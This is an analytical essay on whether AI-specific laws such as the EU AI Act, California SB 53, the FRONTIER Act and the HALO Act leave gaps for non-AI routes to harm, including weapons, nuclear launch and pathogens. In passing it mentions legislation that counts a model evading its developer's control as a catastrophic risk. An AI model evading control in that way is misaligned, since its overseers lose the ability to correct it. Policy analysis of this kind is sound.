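Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems sold, put into service or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The trained drone is plainly AI, but it falls outside the Act as long as its use is purely military. Because the exclusion depends on purpose, a company that sells the same recognition software to an army and a police force has to comply for the police version.

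South Korea's AI law has a similar exception. UNODA lists a September 2026 event on "security exceptions", held alongside the Geneva talks, at which campaigners compared the two laws. For weapons, the AI Act's exclusion matters more than its definition of AI, because the exclusion, which European governments wanted, applies to the most advanced military AI as much as to the simplest.

### Computing power as the trigger

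Rules on the most powerful AI models usually cover a much narrower set of systems than AI in general. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, applies to "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, counting later fine-tuning (Orrick, *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2025). The EU's AI Act sets a lower threshold, presuming that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The developer can contest this, and the Commission can also designate smaller models.

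ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, takes on the order of 10^18 operations to train. A model of that size could do the trained drone's job, and would take tens of millions of times less compute to train than California's threshold. A compute threshold therefore leaves open both the route that uses no AI and the route that uses a smaller model.

Legislators like the threshold because developers can work out in advance whether they will cross it, and because small companies cannot afford to reach it. Its weakness is that it measures the computing used to train a model, while the danger depends on what the model can do. Developers keep achieving the same ability with less computing, partly by training small models on the output of large ones. *California SB 53* (2025) acknowledges in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose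 significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation.

The federal proposals would not make it easy to lower the 10^26 threshold. In the July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act, a bill led by Representative Lori Trahan, a Commerce Department official could raise the threshold by regulation, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The summary mentions no power to lower it. An earlier Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal used the same figure. Under that bill, the energy secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

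Trahan has since revised her bill, and *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares it with two stronger ones. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a developer released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, whose sponsors published an outline on 19 November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. None of the bills is law. For now the binding American rules come from the states, and Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* lists New York, Illinois and Connecticut alongside California.

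*Schiff Introduces Comprehensive Legislation to Enact Commonsense Guardrails* (Office of Sen. Schiff, 2026) describes another Schiff bill, the HALO Act of June 2026, as a response to autonomous and semi-autonomous lethal strikes that use artificial intelligence. If the bill's duties match that description, it is an AI-only rule of the kind described in the three premises.

| Rule | Trigger | Outside the rule |
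|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, AI systems | Software that infers how to produce its output | Simple fixed-rule software; purely military systems |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Presumed above 10^25 training operations | Smaller models, unless the Commission designates them |
| SB 53 | General-purpose model above 10^26 operations | Smaller or specialised models |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 version | Foundation model above 10^26 operations | Smaller models |
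| HALO Act, as its sponsor describes it | Lethal strikes that use AI | Strikes by the signature drone |

### Nuclear launch

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping discussed nuclear weapons when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024. Reuters' *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024) reported that they wanted humans, not artificial intelligence, to make decisions about using them. The official wording of the agreement is broader and does not mention AI. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), the leaders agreed that there must be "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The Chinese version, printed beside it in Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima* (2024), has almost the same sentence.

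As worded, the commitment is technology-neutral, so the third premise fails. A machine that launched missiles without anyone deciding to would violate the commitment whether it ran on a trained model or a timer. A government with a simple automatic system could reply that both sentences come in a paragraph about AI, and that Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters the agreement was a step forward on "AI safety and risk" (White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024)). But the published wording is a better guide than one side's briefing, especially since the two governments released such similar versions. The commitment is still a political statement that doesn't define human control and includes no way to check compliance.

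Simple automation of nuclear launch is a real possibility, because the Soviet Union came close to it in the 1980s. Soviet planners feared that an American first strike would kill the country's leaders before they could order a reply, so in 1985 they put into service Perimeter, a system Western writers often call the Dead Hand. Former Soviet officers later said that leaders could switch it on in a crisis. It would then look for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and check for contact with the high command. If it found explosions and no contact, authority would pass to a small crew in a protected bunker, who could send launch orders to the surviving missiles. According to the journalist David Hoffman, planners considered a version with no crew but rejected it.

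The crewless version would have needed only sensors and a few fixed conditions. It would violate the 2024 sentence as written, but a promise about AI would not cover it, so the second premise clearly holds here. The version the Soviet Union built did leave a decision to people, but they would have been junior officers who knew little beyond what the system had told them. The same problem arises when people approve target lists in a rush. The 2024 sentence does not specify how much the person in control has to know, and it does not bind Russia or any other nuclear power.

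Ordinary software can also mislead decision-makers. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm, and investigators later blamed sunlight reflecting off clouds. A rule that applied only to AI would not have affected whether an officer had to check the warning.

Donald Trump and Xi reached an understanding in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 whose terms seem to depend on the use of AI. According to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), people "should always be involved" when SI (superintelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI) makes a military decision, and SI should not carry out major military actions on its own. China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported that Xi spoke of keeping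 AI under human control.

This understanding covers far more kinds of military action than the one in Lima, but it doesn't cover an automatic launch system without AI. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, neither side put it in a written statement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither has explained how anyone would monitor it. If officials came to treat it as the successor to the 2024 sentence, they would lose the older wording's coverage of automatic launch systems without AI.

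Congress faces the same choice of whether to limit a rule to AI. According to Sen. Schiff's office, the HALO Act would prohibit removing a human from the chain of decisions that starts or ends the use of nuclear weapons. The prohibition would cover a system like the crewless Perimeter only if it isn't limited to the Pentagon's use of AI. The US government's 2022 nuclear policy review had already promised to keep a human "in the loop" for such decisions, with or without AI, but a later president can drop a policy. No civilian program launches nuclear missiles, so drafters could write the prohibition without mentioning AI and with almost no risk of banning harmless software.

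### Biological misuse

Laws meant to stop someone from making a dangerous pathogen can apply at several points, including the AI model that might give advice and the company that might supply the genetic material.

Rules on models by nature apply only to AI. Under SB 53, developers must deal with "catastrophic risk", which Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The definition lists helping someone create a biological weapon as one way a model could do this. It excludes harm to which the model did not materially contribute, and risks from information the model gives in much the same form as a public source. The California Assembly noted the second exemption in its analysis of the bill.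 The July version of the FRONTIER Act likewise counts only assistance that is "not otherwise publicly available".

With these exclusions, legislators in effect accepted the second premise, that people can learn dangerous things without AI, and made developers answerable only for what a model adds. That is fair to developers, who cannot be responsible for the contents of a university library, but it means someone else has to deal with a person who learns dangerous things there.

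Screening of DNA orders reaches that person as well. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* explains that researchers can design a DNA or RNA sequence on a computer and order it like any other laboratory supply from a company that makes it and ships it to them. In January 2026 Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act. According to *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (Bergeson and Hutton, 2026), the bill would require the Commerce Department to make suppliers screen both their orders and their customers. According to BillTrack50, suppliers would look for "sequences of concern" and verify who the customer is, and the duties would also apply to companies that produce and distribute synthesis equipment.

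This is a component rule, and its trigger does not depend on AI. A supplier checks an order the same way whether the customer used a model, worked out the design alone or copied it from a journal. Concern about AI is still part of the reason for the bill, and it can be a good reason to pass a rule that does not mention AI. In *Cotton, Klobuchar Intro Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, Rocco presents the bill as a response to AI making it easier to design and acquire dangerous sequences. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organisation, also endorses the bill and calls screening a near-term way to reduce risk.

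Screening also has gaps. Suppliers can stop only orders they recognise as dangerous, an American law does not bind every foreign supplier, and some pathogens can be obtained without ordering any DNA. The anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people in the United States, involved neither AI nor synthetic DNA. The FBI traced the material to a US Army laboratory. Safeguards on models can help where screening is weak, since they also block advice to customers of foreign suppliers. But they help only while no equally capable model without safeguards is available. Otherwise, a person who is refused advice by one model can switch to another, which in the cost model is a substitute at almost no extra cost.

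### What AI adds to the harm

Defenders of AI-only rules can dispute the first premise. Two systems that do the same thing in a single case may still differ in how many people can use them, or how often.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 people in the world could make a certain pathogen unaided, and that an AI model without safeguards would let another 49,000 do it. If everyone is equally likely to try, the model multiplies the danger by 50. Perfect safeguards would remove 98 percent of the total, so an AI-only rule would be well worth having even though the original 1,000 people would be as dangerous as before. If the model helped only 100 more people, the same safeguards would remove about 9 percent. Much of the disagreement about AI rules for biology is over which of these cases is closer to the truth.

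The drones are closer to the second case, at least when used against military vehicles on open ground, where stored patterns work well. In a crowded town, the trained drone may find targets that the signature drone would miss, so a ban on AI would reduce attacks there. The first premise can therefore hold for one use of a weapon and fail for another.

An AI-only rule leaves little or no gap when the AI itself is the source of the danger, because there is hardly any way to cause the same harm without AI. The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model evading the control of its developer or user, and the SAFE AI Act would let the government require limits on how fast a company's models gain abilities. The closest older parallel is a computer worm that spreads further than its author planned, as the Morris worm did in 1988. A court convicted its author under the general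 law on computer misuse.

### Other law on the other route

A second reply accepts all three premises but denies that the gap matters, because general law already covers the other route. Fraud is the easiest example, since cheating pensioners by letter is the same crime whether a chatbot or a person writes the letters. *The Great American AI Act* (2026), a commentary by the law firm McGuireWoods on a federal AI proposal, observes that AI may change how misconduct happens, but that regulators and prosecutors still rely heavily on existing frameworks. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would also have preserved generally applicable laws while displacing some state rules on AI developers.

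The reply is weaker when the general law applies later than the AI rule, or to a different person. Fraud law punishes the swindler after the fraud. A law like SB 53 requires a developer to assess and publish risks before anything has gone wrong, and people who cause the same harm by other means have no comparable duty. The general law can cover an act without providing the prevention that legislators wanted from a new rule.

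European law on automated decisions shows how a general rule can fill such a gap. The AI Act treats AI software that sorts job applicants as high-risk. An employer could avoid that label by scoring applicants with a simple spreadsheet formula and rejecting everyone below a fixed mark, which might be just as unfair. But Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR, gives people a right, with exceptions, not to face significant decisions based solely on automated processing, whether or not it involves AI.

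The word "solely" seems to allow the same evasion as the button on the launcher, since an employer could have a manager approve every rejection. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It held that producing an automated credit score counts as an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on the score. A drafter worried about officers who approve target lists in seconds could use the same test and ask how much they relied on the output. The test would be hard to apply in war, where the evidence of what an officer relied on is often secret.

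### Rules that cover too much

Widening a rule to cover the non-AI route can also bring in software that nobody is worried about. If the AI Act applied to every program that produces a recommendation, it would cover spreadsheets and shops' sales forecasts. Its recital excludes simple software for this reason, but the exclusion also leaves the non-AI route outside the Act.

The strength of this objection depends on the rest of the rule. The AI Act also limits most of its duties to particular uses, and the Commission expects the vast majority of AI systems to face no requirements under it. Under a wider definition, those duties would therefore reach a spreadsheet that ranks job applicants but not one that adds up a school's budget. The burden would fall mostly on small firms with simple tools, which would have to document methods that a regulator could quickly understand. A lighter duty for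 transparent methods would meet most of that complaint.

Rules on weapons need the technological filter even less, because few harmless products select and attack targets.

### The debate over technology-neutral law

Legal scholars debated this choice long before the current wave of AI laws, mostly in relation to the internet. Governments had adopted the slogan that law should be technology-neutral, and in 2006 Bert-Jaap Koops, a Dutch scholar of law and technology, pointed out that the slogan combined several aims. Some people wanted the same rules online and offline, some wanted to stop the law from favouring one company's technology, and others wanted statutes that would last. Koops thought neutrality a reasonable starting point, but warned that a rule abstract enough to last may leave people unsure what it requires.

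In 2007 Chris Reed, a British specialist in computer law, distinguished two senses of technology neutrality that are easily confused. A law is indifferent to technology if it applies in the same way whatever technology someone uses. It is neutral about implementation if it singles out a technology but does not prefer one version of it. The UN's characterisation of autonomous weapons is indifferent. The AI Act is largely neutral about implementation, since it treats neural networks and expert systems alike, but it is not indifferent, because it excludes systems that run on simple fixed rules. A government can therefore truthfully call both texts technology-neutral, but in different senses.

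Lyria Bennett Moses, an Australian legal scholar, questions whether technology should be the target of regulation. She argues that a new technology often draws attention to a problem, but that the problem rarely has the same boundaries as the technology. She also writes that technical change can create conduct that no rule covers, make it unclear how an old rule applies, leave an old rule covering too much or too little, or make the rule obsolete. On this view, a legislator who wants an AI law should first identify which of these problems AI has caused. A model that escapes its developer's control is probably a case that no rule covers, but a drone that picks its own target is not, since the Harpy did that without machine learning.

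Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor who writes about weapons, also notes that states seldom manage to amend treaties, so a treaty tied to one technology can stay formally in force after the technology has moved on. A more general treaty lasts longer but gives governments more room to interpret it in their own favour. The laser protocol's narrow terms, for example, are fairly clear but don't cover other ways of blinding people.

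Koops's worry about certainty is the best argument these writers offer for AI-only rules, but it is weaker than it looks because the definition of AI is also uncertain. The Commission needed 64 paragraphs to explain what an AI system is, and a manufacturer of pattern-matching software would still be unsure after reading them whether their product counts. Some words in "selects and attacks targets without human intervention" are also disputed, but they describe what people fear.

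### Three questions for judging a gap

A legislator who finds that a rule depends on AI can ask three questions before deciding whether to widen it.

**Is the route without AI feasible, and would it cause similar harm?** The comparison should include cost, skill and scale as well as the result of one successful use. A route that only a few experts can take may be worth leaving to the police, but a manufacturer that can switch to stored patterns for a small extra cost will do so once the rule becomes a burden. The answer may also change over time. Stored patterns improve when a ban on AI gives makers a reason to invest in them, and they become a weaker substitute when trained models can recognise things that no engineer can describe.

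**Does other law cover it?** Other law has to apply to the same conduct at a useful time. Coverage is very wide for biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 applies to agents and toxins "whatever their origin or method of production" unless their types and quantities have a peaceful justification. This purpose criterion is much like the one for chemicals. No treaty covers automated nuclear launch, which is addressed only by political statements and national policy.

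The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme for years after joining it. The convention's wide coverage on paper is therefore a poor reason to neglect DNA screening, which gives a company something specific to check. The GDPR has stronger enforcement because every EU country has a data protection authority that can impose fines, though applicants who never learn that a formula rejected them are unlikely to complain.

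If the HALO Act covers only strikes that use AI, it does moderately badly on these questions. The signature drone is feasible, and in many places it would do harm similar to the trained drone's. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 covers the signature drone, but the Pentagon enforces the directive against itself, and a defence secretary can rewrite it without asking Congress. Schiff says he wants to put safeguards into statute, where a secretary cannot remove them, but the bill as described would do this only for the trained drone. Congress could include the signature drone by using the directive's definition.
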